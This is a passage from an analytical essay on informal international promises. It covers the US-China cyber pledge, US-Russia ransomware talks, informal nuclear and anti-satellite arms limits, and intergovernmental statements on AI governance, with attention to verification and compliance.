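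The anti-corruption campaign started earlier, soon after Xi took power in late 2012. Xi was punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes, so the campaign could have reduced hacking if some officers had been using military computers to steal for private customers. This is plausible, but FireEye does not name any hacker caught in the campaign.

Some hackers may have become harder to find. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, and built some of the new ones to avoid detection. Another kept the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016 while breaking into chemical companies in three countries. FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups, which makes it less likely that they all cut back their activity because they were ordered to.

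Others changed targets. FireEye and other security companies told Reuters that Chinese state hackers were spying more on political and military targets elsewhere, including in Russia, Japan and South Korea. One group that had repeatedly attacked American energy companies was now pursuing diplomats and government offices in Russia and other former Soviet republics. The 2015 promise allowed that kind of spying. Some of the decline in hacking against the United States may therefore have come from moving hackers to other targets, without reducing hacking overall.

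Fear of sanctions cannot explain the decline in mid-2014, because Obama did not create the power to impose them until April 2015. It could explain the second drop, in the summer of 2015. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, partly credited the threat of sanctions, along with the indictments and the embarrassment of exposure.

American pressure and Chinese reforms had most likely already reduced the hacking before the two presidents met, so China's promise partly described what it was doing anyway, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But the promise may still have had some effect. A threat works best when its target knows what will satisfy the other side, and the promise made clear which hacking China had to give up to avoid sanctions and which it could keep.

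### A promise about intent

The United States could not have counted violations of the promise even if it had detected every intrusion, because whether a theft broke the promise depended on its purpose. FireEye told Reuters that Chinese hackers had entered at least two American companies in 2016 and left back doors for later use. Both companies had government contracts, so the hackers may have been after military information, which the promise allowed them to take.

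Another group had access to an American technology company's network from August 2015 to March 2016 and gathered files on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. FireEye acknowledges that nobody can classify such a theft as military or commercial without knowing who used the data afterwards. In June 2016 a senior American official told Reuters that the government was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

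### Sixteen sectors and a working group

In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline to the US East Coast, causing shortages. American officials suspected the criminals were in Russia but did not accuse the Russian government of involvement. Another gang, REvil, attacked the meat producer JBS about two weeks before Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June.

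Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack, "period". The list followed the US government's definition of critical infrastructure, which Reuters noted includes telecommunications, healthcare, food and energy. It was more specific than UN norm (f), under which each state decides for itself what is critical. But Putin did not promise to respect it. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), the two men agreed only to have experts work on understandings about what was off limits and follow up on particular cases.

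Biden combined an appeal to self-interest with a warning. He asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and Putin said it would matter. He also told him that the United States had significant cyber capabilities and would use them if Russia violated these basic norms. (Biden denied that this was a threat.)

Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council and Anne Neuberger of the US National Security Council led the experts. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, a chapter published by the Russian research organisation PIR Center, reports that informal consultations on ransomware had begun before the summit. By mid-July the group had met online four times.

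Shakirov's autumn 2022 analysis, *Mutual Warning*, explains that the Americans gave priority to ransomware in the talks, while Moscow hoped to revive a wider dialogue that would include the security of military command systems. The two sides also disagreed about evidence. American intelligence agencies had to decide which information about suspects they could safely share, and Russian investigators complained that they were not getting enough. Russia valued the talks partly because they were with Washington. In autumn 2021 the two governments submitted their first joint draft UN resolution on information security.

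For months, the ransomware bargain produced few visible results. The FBI's deputy director said he saw "no indication" that Russia had acted against the gangs, although another American official spoke of "initial steps" (both quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the United States Should Have Invited Russia*).

### The arrests

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 members of REvil. Its officers seized more than 426 million roubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars, according to MSSP Alert's *REvil Ransomware Arrests*. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an American official credited Biden's diplomacy for the raids and said that one of the men had carried out the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

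Hackers had disrupted Ukrainian government websites the same day, and Russian troops were massing near Ukraine. The official insisted that the arrests had nothing to do with that crisis, but many observers were less sure. SC Media reported suspicions that Russia was doing the minimum to avoid sanctions, or hoping that the West would hesitate to risk losing Russia's cooperation in a dispute over Ukraine.

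The arrests were also a smaller concession by Russia than they looked, because they targeted a gang that was no longer active. REvil had shut down in 2021, and SecurityWeek notes that the United States had run its own operation to disrupt it.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion less than six weeks later, and the White House then left the talks and closed the channel. Khramov said that by then the two sides had exchanged lists of critical infrastructure and Russia had proposed joint measures to protect it (TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). The working group was over, though the US cyber ambassador Nathaniel Fick later said that some contact on cyber security continued elsewhere, according to Digital Watch.

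Russian courts had extended the suspects' detention three times by autumn 2022, but only eight of the 14 reached court. Four received prison sentences in October 2024. SecurityWeek gives the longest as six years, while The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) gives it as six and a half. In June 2025 a court in St Petersburg gave the other four five-year sentences and released them immediately because they had already spent long enough in custody.

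Those four men were convicted of crimes involving stolen payment cards, mostly American ones, not of REvil's ransomware attacks. Russian investigators chose a charge about illegal payments in January 2022, while the channel was still open, though Russia could blame the United States for withholding evidence and then ending the talks.

Ransomware attacks did fall that spring. Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency attributed the decline to the sanctions imposed on Russia over Ukraine, which had hampered the gangs' operations (Peachey, 2022, *Sanctions imposed on Russia over Ukraine invasion hit ransomware gangs*). If he was right, the decline did not depend on any promise from Moscow.

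### Controlling the hackers

A government can keep a promise about other people's conduct only if it can control them. In 2015 Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, since he could not answer for every American either, and asked only that the Chinese government not sponsor theft and that it act when it learned of any.

Even that required more control than outsiders often assumed China had. FireEye describes a mix of soldiers, civilian officials, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and doubts that the state directed them all to the same degree. Xi's reforms tightened his control over the official groups. This complicates the evidence, because the reforms may have reduced the hacking even without a promise, and may also have made the promise easier to keep.

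Russia's main problem was a lack of will. Its security service was able to raid 25 addresses, so it can evidently find hackers when it wants to. But ransomware gangs are private criminals, and arresting them takes effort that mainly benefits foreigners. States are expected to make much the same effort under the UN norm on the use of territory, which Russia had accepted years earlier.

The war then gave both governments reasons to tolerate private hackers whom they might otherwise have restrained. Russia's foreign ministry described Killnet, a group attacking NATO countries, as a "community of Russian programmers". Washington ignored attacks on Russia by Ukraine's volunteer "IT army", which included citizens of Western countries. A government that can control its hackers may stop doing so when relations worsen, so a rival cannot assess that control once and then rely on it.

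### When the relationship fails

Linking a weak promise to other issues can make it worth keeping, but it also exposes the promise to disputes over those issues. In the model of repeated promises, restraint is worthwhile only if a state gives enough weight to the next round. In the example with a prize of 20 and discovery after one round, sanctions on a discovered cheat lowered this threshold from 0.89 to 0.81.

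Now suppose that the state faces the same sanctions whether it cheats or not, because they punish something else. The payoffs from cheating alone, mutual restraint and the end of cooperation all fall by 2, from 20, 3 and 1 to 18, 1 and −1. The threshold is (18 − 1) / (18 + 1), which is 0.89 again. The sanctions still hurt the state, but they no longer give it a reason to keep this promise. Rewards also stop supporting the promise if the other side withdraws them over a different dispute.

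Russia was in roughly this position after February 2022. Washington had imposed heavy sanctions over Ukraine and ended the talks that Moscow valued, so arresting more hackers would have gained Russia little. The United States could have offered to lift some sanctions in return for arrests, but that would have meant easing its punishment for an invasion to get help fighting cybercrime.

The 2015 promise did not face a comparable test during the months that FireEye studied. Obama still held his sanctions in reserve, and the twice-yearly talks were going well enough that China sent senior officials in June 2016 even after the US homeland security secretary had pulled out. FireEye's count ends eight months after the promise, too soon to show whether the restraint lasted.

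The ransomware bargain also required more contact between governments than the trade secrets bargain did. China could stop its own hackers from stealing trade secrets without talking to the United States. Russia needed names and evidence from Washington to prosecute people for attacks on American companies, so closing the channel made cooperation harder even if both sides had still wanted it.

The United States and Russia already had a binding agreement for some of this work, a 1999 treaty on mutual legal assistance, but it did not keep them working together after the invasion. In December 2025 Khramov said that cooperation could resume on the basis of that treaty, which he described as still in effect, if Washington wanted it (Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025)).

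## Restraint that can be seen and restraint that cannot: informal arms limits

Arms limits show how much it matters whether rivals can observe each other, because some weapons are easy to see and others are nearly invisible. A missile silo takes months to dig and stays in place, while a bunker full of warheads looks the same from above as an empty one. Since 1979, rival powers have held back on long-range missiles, battlefield nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and missiles that destroy satellites without a treaty in force. Since February 2026, they have also had no treaty in force on the warheads that New START used to limit.

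### SALT II: launchers that satellites could count

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) in June 1979. It limited each side to a combined 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling later to 2,250. Of these, at most 1,320 could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Carter stopped seeking the Senate's approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Ronald Reagan never sought it. But Reagan announced that the United States would abide by the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer record that both sides kept to the treaty's rules on this basis for several years.

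The SALT II treaty mainly limited weapons that satellites could photograph. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines, and both had agreed not to hide them or interfere with the satellites. Neither side could see how many warheads a particular missile carried, so if a state had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as having them. The US Air Force added small fairings to the wings of the B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that the Soviets could tell them apart from other B-52Gs in satellite photographs.

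The limits were loose enough to let both arsenals grow, as Downs and colleagues objected, but they still required some sacrifice. In 1985 Reagan retired a working missile submarine so that a new one could enter service without exceeding one of the ceilings.

In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. He accused the Soviet Union of encoding the radio signals from its test missiles, which American analysts used to judge the missiles' performance, and of deploying a second new type of long-range missile when the treaty allowed only one. Moscow replied that the second missile was a permitted update of an old one. That November the United States exceeded the 1,320 ceiling by equipping one more B-52 with cruise missiles.

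The two sides argued mainly about the weight and performance of missiles, which a satellite can't photograph, and much less about the number of silos. This dispute probably wasn't the only reason the arrangement ended. Many of Reagan's officials had disliked the treaty from the start, and it would have expired at the end of 1985 even if both sides had ratified it.

### The withdrawals of 1991–92: warheads that nobody counted

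Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons meant for battlefields and naval war, such as artillery shells and depth charges. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, thousands of them were in Soviet republics that were about to become independent. A treaty would have taken years. On 27 September, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar pledges, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

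The two sides arranged no inspections and no exchange of figures. Americans could watch some of the trains and ships but could not count the warheads in the bunkers. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stock in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, so even an accurate count of those Russia had destroyed would not have shown how many it had left.

By mid-1992 Russia had withdrawn its tactical nuclear weapons from the other republics, and the United States had withdrawn most of its own from abroad. Russia later said it had cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not finished destroying its ground forces' weapons. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the 1991–92 statements had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations.

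Both governments have begun to reverse parts of the withdrawals, though neither has renounced them. Russia said in 2023 that it had moved tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus. The United States is developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for its attack submarines, which have not carried one since the withdrawals.

The two rivals could make these promises without verification because neither would have gained much by cheating. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so NATO hardly needed nuclear shells that would have landed in Germany, and both governments feared theft more than each other. Washington would not have welcomed a hidden stock of old artillery shells, but the shells would not have changed who won a war. Verification matters more when a hidden violation could do more harm.

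### Test moratoria: large explosions and small ones

Gorbachev's reply to Bush also included a one-year moratorium on nuclear tests, a declared halt that a state can end when it chooses. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990. The United States stopped in 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996 (Rusten 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times, most recently in 2017.

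The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would make the halt permanent, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Anews' *UN chief says nuclear tests shatter trust, wants global test ban* (2026) reports 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. All three have signed the treaty and so have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose, which means their moratoria are not purely voluntary. The five permanent members of the Security Council said in 2016 that any nuclear test explosion would defeat that purpose, according to Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

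A large underground nuclear test is hard to hide because it shakes the ground in a recognisable way. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces relatively more of the slower waves that shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists tell the two apart by comparing the strength of these waves with that of the faster ones, and they locate the source from the times at which the waves reach different stations. Radioactive gases may also leak from the test chamber and drift to detectors in other countries.

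The CTBTO, the organisation set up to run the treaty, already operates 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities worldwide. They can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and they detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, according to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026).

The ban starts far below that level. Rusten notes that the treaty's negotiators agreed to prohibit any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, so a test with a yield of ten tonnes breaks the rule just as one of ten thousand tonnes does. A tester can also muffle a blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The hot gas expands and presses on the walls more gently, so less of the energy enters the rock as waves. In theory this can weaken the signal about seventyfold, but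 the state has to dispose of the excavated rock without anyone noticing.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025 Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said within days that these would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin nevertheless told officials to prepare proposals on resuming tests, and said Russia would have to respond in kind if the United States or another party to the treaty tested (CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026)). China said it was keeping to its own moratorium.

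In February 2026 the US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, using decoupling to hide it, and preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes him as saying that Trump's order referred to Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoria. China called the charge an outright lie, invented to excuse American testing. Russia has also denied testing.

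The published evidence that China conducted a secret nuclear test is thin. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan, which he thought was almost certainly a single explosion "right near" China's Lop Nur site. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* gives his estimate as about ten tons, though decoupling could make a much larger test look that small. The CTBTO recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart, which JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places well over 100 km from the test site. Floyd (2026) said that the events were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could confidently identify their cause from this data alone. The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. Outsiders therefore have no good reason to believe the accusation, though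 they cannot disprove it.

China has the same problem if it is not testing in secret. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that China is. If the tests were large enough for the monitoring network to catch them in 95% of years, one year without a detection would lower the official's suspicion to about 1%. If they were so small that the network caught them in only 5% of years, one year without a detection would leave the suspicion at 19%, and ten such years would still leave it at 13%. In the model of repeated promises, a breach that may never be detected has an infinite detection lag, so no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

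Doubts about small tests have now spread to the rest of the promise not to test. Yeaw argued that because nobody can detect the smallest tests, the treaty "becomes basically a fig leaf" (TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*). He said the United States would test on an equal basis because it would not accept an "intolerable disadvantage" (TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*). Russia's ambassador in Geneva warned that if the United States left its moratorium, other states would follow in a domino effect (Digi24's *Rusia amenință SUA că reluarea testelor nucleare poate declanșa*). Suspicions that nobody can confirm could therefore lead states to conduct tests large enough to detect.

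Yeaw ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, so an American test might be a small one underground. The norm might then survive only where others can check compliance, which in practice would mean a ban on tests above about 500 tonnes. But openly announcing a small test would remove rivals' main reason for denying theirs.

The United States had not resumed explosive testing by the autumn of 2026, though pressure to do so continued. The October 2025 resolution supporting the test ban passed the UN General Assembly by 168 votes to one, with the United States voting against it for the first time. In August 2026 Yeaw again said that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations (Salem (2026), in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). Later that month the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption would "erode decades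 of restraint" and could set off reciprocal tests (Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

The United States is also trying to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests. On 30 September, the agency that looks after American nuclear warheads announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada for this purpose (NNSA 2026). An official said that the agency had prepared a very large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a hidden test (Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*). Such work can settle suspicion, but it can also raise it. Rusten records that Russia and others questioned earlier American experiments of this kind, and that satellite pictures have shown new tunnels and buildings at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites.

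She recommends that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty start talks on joint methods for detecting very small nuclear tests, for voluntary use before the test-ban treaty enters into force. The methods would probably include standard equipment for monitoring neutrons. A chain reaction releases a burst of neutrons, so a detector beside the experiment could register a reaction much too small for a distant seismic station to identify.

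### The satellite pledge: debris that everyone can track

In April 2022 the United States promised, without requiring anything in return, not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles fired from the ground, sea or air. The promise leaves out a great deal, including building such missiles, test-firing them at an empty point in space, jamming satellites and firing at satellites in a war.

Within that narrow scope, cheating is nearly impossible to hide. Satellites with heat sensors detect the launch, and the collision breaks the target into fragments that radars in several countries can track for years. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 destructive tests since 1968, which left more than 6,300 pieces of debris. The most recent, by Russia in November 2021, created over 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter (Payload's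 *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing*). The State Department called the pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties", a description that fits few cyber norms.

By August 2026 almost 40 other states had made the same promise, and the Trump administration was still promoting it at the UN, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint force needs kinetic and non kinetic weapons for space war* (2026). Only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite in this way: the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India (Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022)). Of these, only the United States has made the promise, so the other states that made it gave up something they had never done.

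Russia and China voted against a General Assembly resolution supporting the idea in December 2022. They had long promoted a draft treaty against weapons in space, which the United States opposed without offering an alternative, according to Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. In October 2026 Russia and six other former Soviet states again called for a legally binding agreement (VietnamPlus' *SNG cảnh báo nguy cơ không gian bị biến thành chiến trường*). Still, neither Russia nor China is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since the pledge began. They may be holding back because the debris would threaten their own satellites too.

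American military plans are now the main strain on the pledge. *New Anti-Satellite Weapons Now Officially A Top U.S. Priority* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the head of US Space Command wants a "credible, acknowledged" means of damaging or destroying enemy satellites. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI expects that others would see the space-based part of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as a possible anti-satellite weapon. Neither programme breaks the pledge, and the United States can test an anti-satellite weapon without hitting anything. But rivals who see it developing one will have less reason to value its promise not to make debris.

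### New START after February 2026

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. It expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump declined, called the treaty badly negotiated and asked for a new one that included China (Höller 2026, *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*). On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits anyway, as long as the United States did not exceed them.

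This was a conditional promise by one side, much like Reagan's on SALT II. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Neither government confirmed it. After the six months, Kommersant reported that Washington had shown no interest in extending the limits and that no dialogue was under way. A source told the newspaper that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Gennady Gatilov, the Russian ambassador in Geneva, blamed the lapse on the United States' readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire*, 2026).

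He presumably meant the spare room on American missiles. The Minuteman III, for example, can carry three warheads, but the United States reduced the load to one each. Crews could add warheads under the nose cone without building a new missile or silo, and satellite images would not show the difference. Under the treaty, inspectors visited bases at short notice, picked a missile and counted the objects on its front end. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which also ended the exchange of data. Since then, Höller writes, both sides have had to rely on intelligence assessments.

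The limits on launchers are easier to check, but checking them is still not simple. Russia had long complained that the United States left 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 bombers out of its totals because it had converted them (Sputnik, *The New START Treaty*, 2026). From above, a converted submarine looks much like any other. In 2025 Congress set aside money to make such tubes usable again, which suggests Russia had some reason to worry.

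Nobody outside the American and Russian governments can say whether both countries still keep to 1,550 warheads, and each government can be certain only about itself. Each side's intelligence agencies would probably notice a large change by the other, because moving hundreds of warheads takes trucks, guards and weeks of work at the bases, but they could easily miss a few dozen.

When Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they did not replace the limits. Besides their sentence about nuclear war, they agreed to hold dialogues on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear risks. They announced no concrete arms control agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Xi proposed regular high-level meetings and a way for the three to communicate in a crisis. China, which has more than 600 warheads, wants the United States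 and Russia, which have over 5,000 each, to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit. It has refused three-way talks since 2019 and instead offers an agreement not to use nuclear weapons first (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026)). Satellites could not verify that promise before a state broke it.

### Why inspectors are hard to accept

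In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals seldom let each other inspect their weapons, even though inspections could ease the doubt that hidden weapons cause. An agreement needs enough monitoring to convince each side that the other is complying, but the same monitoring may also show where the inspected state keeps its weapons, how they work and how weak the state is. That may leave the state less safe than if it had never agreed to limit its arms.

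In an invented example, inspections range from 0 (none) to 10 (full access). The United States would need at least a 6 to be confident that Russia isn't cheating, while Russia would feel exposed by anything above a 4. Both governments may prefer the limit to an arms race, but no inspection would satisfy them both. A better satellite might lower what the United States needs to a 3, which would make a deal possible without either government trusting the other any more.

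Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq shows that the fear can be reasonable. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections for banned weapons there to eavesdrop on the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein.

The theory fits most of the cases here. SALT II relied on satellites that both sides were already flying. States can check compliance with the satellite pledge or a ban on large nuclear tests without access to anyone's territory. But to check stored warheads or very small tests, foreign inspectors would have to enter bunkers and tunnels where a state keeps some of its most valuable secrets. China's officials cite the gap in arsenal size when they refuse limits, but secrecy may matter too, since a country with a smaller arsenal has more to lose if an enemy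 learns where its weapons are.

Careful design of monitoring can ease the problem. New START let the inspected side cover its warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their shape, and neutron monitors could perhaps show whether a chain reaction had occurred without exposing a weapon's design. The theory explains the 1991–92 withdrawals less well, because the two sides made them without any monitoring. It applies best when an undetected breach would be dangerous. Fearon's point about haggling also remains, since governments that could agree on inspections may still disagree about how much each should cut.

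### Did the promises cost anything?

States may have promised to give up only the arms they no longer wanted. Downs and colleagues raised this objection about treaties, and it is a strong objection for informal arms limits.

The satellite pledge is the clearest example. The Secure World Foundation said it made explicit what had been implicit American policy since 2008 (SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing*, 2022). Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests bring a state little strategic or military benefit. Rusten notes that American secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that there is no technical or military need for explosive nuclear tests. The United States would also give up an advantage by resuming them.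 It has conducted more than a thousand tests and China about 45, so China would have more to learn from a new round. Specialists interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to test too and catch up. Russia may have made its offer on warheads partly because its war in Ukraine has left little money for an arms race (NDTV's *Won't Breach Limits Of Expired Nuclear Treaty If US Does Same*).

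Some restraint did mean giving up something useful. Reagan gave up a usable submarine. China stopped testing in 1996, when it knew far less about its warheads than the Americans knew about theirs. In 2020 Trump's officials debated conducting a nuclear test to pressure Russia and China. They did not conduct one, though the norm against testing was only one of several reasons.

The decades of restraint are weak evidence that informal limits last, because for most of that time few governments wanted to do what they had promised not to do. The limits face a harder test now that China is expanding its arsenal, American officials are arguing for nuclear tests, and American generals want weapons that can destroy satellites.

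The table also doesn't clearly support the idea that visible restraint lasts longer. SALT II covered some of the most visible weapons and held for seven years, while the 1991–92 withdrawals covered some of the least visible and have mostly held for more than thirty. Long duration is more closely associated with limits that required states to give up little. But for hidden weapons, the duration is partly a guess, because outsiders can't tell when the restraint stopped.

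| Case | What the other side can see | Reciprocity | Cost of restraint | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II limits | Silos, submarines and bombers, but not missile performance | Each side complied as long as the other did | Moderate: arsenals could grow, but some usable weapons had to go | About 7 years, until the United States exceeded a limit in 1986 |
| Tactical withdrawals, 1991–92 | Some movements, but not stored warheads | Parallel announcements, with no way to check | Low: most of the weapons had lost their purpose | Over 30 years in large part, with disputes and partial reversals |
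| Nuclear test moratoria | Explosions above about 500 tonnes, but not very small ones | Russia says it will test if the United States does, and the United States wants an "equal basis" | Low for the United States and Russia, higher for China | 30 years for large tests, disputed for small ones |
| Anti-satellite test pledge | Launches and debris, visible to many states | None required, and Russia and China have not joined | Low: such tests bring little benefit | Over 4 years so far |
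| New START limits after expiry | Launchers, but not the warheads on each missile | Russia's promise depends on American restraint, and the United States has made none | Uncertain: both could add warheads, but an arms race is expensive | Since February 2026, with no public proof that either side complies |

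## What governments have promised each other about AI

Governments have promised each other much less about AI than they did about missiles. Many have signed statements of principle, and smaller groups have promised to keep humans in control of weapons. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. But the two countries have not accepted any common text that limits how either may develop AI, although Donald Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping would set some "joint guardrails".

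### Principles that almost anyone can sign

Most of the principles come from a series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UN General Assembly added two resolutions in 2024. Nobody reviews whether governments follow any of these texts.

| Text | Who joined | Who stayed out | Most exact promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, which Britain did not invite | To identify the risks of frontier AI together |
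| American resolution at the UN, March 2024 | All member states, without a vote | Nobody | Not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended | To work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Chinese resolution at the UN, July 2024 | All member states, without a vote | Nobody | To help poorer countries develop and use AI |
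| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain | Nothing with a number or a deadline |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power | Nothing with a number or a deadline |

At Bletchley, governments accepted that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. It was unusual for the United States and China to agree on this in writing. But the sentence describes a danger without committing any government to act on it, so no government could break it.

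The ministers who met in Seoul tried to be more practical. They wanted to define the point at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards. One such ability might be helping an amateur make a biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit nine months later, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. Hardly any other promise in the series had a deadline, and there was little complaint when this one was missed.

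Paris was also where governments first disagreed openly about whether to sign. Britain refused, partly because it said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. By contrast, JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry.

Both signed in New Delhi a year later, although American policy had not softened. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was easier to sign because it called for secure and trustworthy AI in general terms and listed voluntary projects that countries could join. Many governments agreed to a text that required little change from any of them, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

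China and the United States co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI, and both resolutions leave out military AI. The American resolution comes close to prohibiting systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but each government decides for itself which systems those are.

Governments have also negotiated a binding treaty on AI, though not between the main rivals. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed under Joe Biden. It requires its parties to protect human rights when they use AI. But it excludes national defence and lets parties exempt national security, so making it binding did not help governments agree on the subjects where they most distrust each other.

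The General Assembly has also set up two bodies that do not depend on who hosts the next summit. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals and review the research each year. The panel covers only non-military AI and cannot tell governments what to do. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

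The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which any government may attend and which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its chairs write a summary of the discussion, so no government has the veto it would have in the Global Mechanism on cyber security. But governments can ignore the summary more easily because they never agreed to its wording.

China is keener on these bodies than the United States. After the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, China's foreign ministry again called for the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The two countries therefore disagree about who should write the rules as well as what the rules should be.

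The wording of these principles has not lasted well. The eleven UN cyber norms survived partly because governments kept restating the same list, whereas each AI summit host writes a new statement around its own priorities. Governments never withdrew the warning about catastrophic harm, but they stopped repeating it within 15 months. The Paris statement praised the earlier summits but left the warning out.

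Governments promised so little in these texts that their conduct is hard to judge. The missing Seoul thresholds are the nearest thing to a breach. Governments also seldom cite the principles against each other. That could change, since the Chinese resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which Beijing could invoke against American limits on chip sales.

### Human control of weapons

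In November 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, most of them American allies or partners, but China and Russia had not. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon, but the states that endorsed it accept that senior officials should oversee the riskiest military uses of AI, and that armed forces should test their systems and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.

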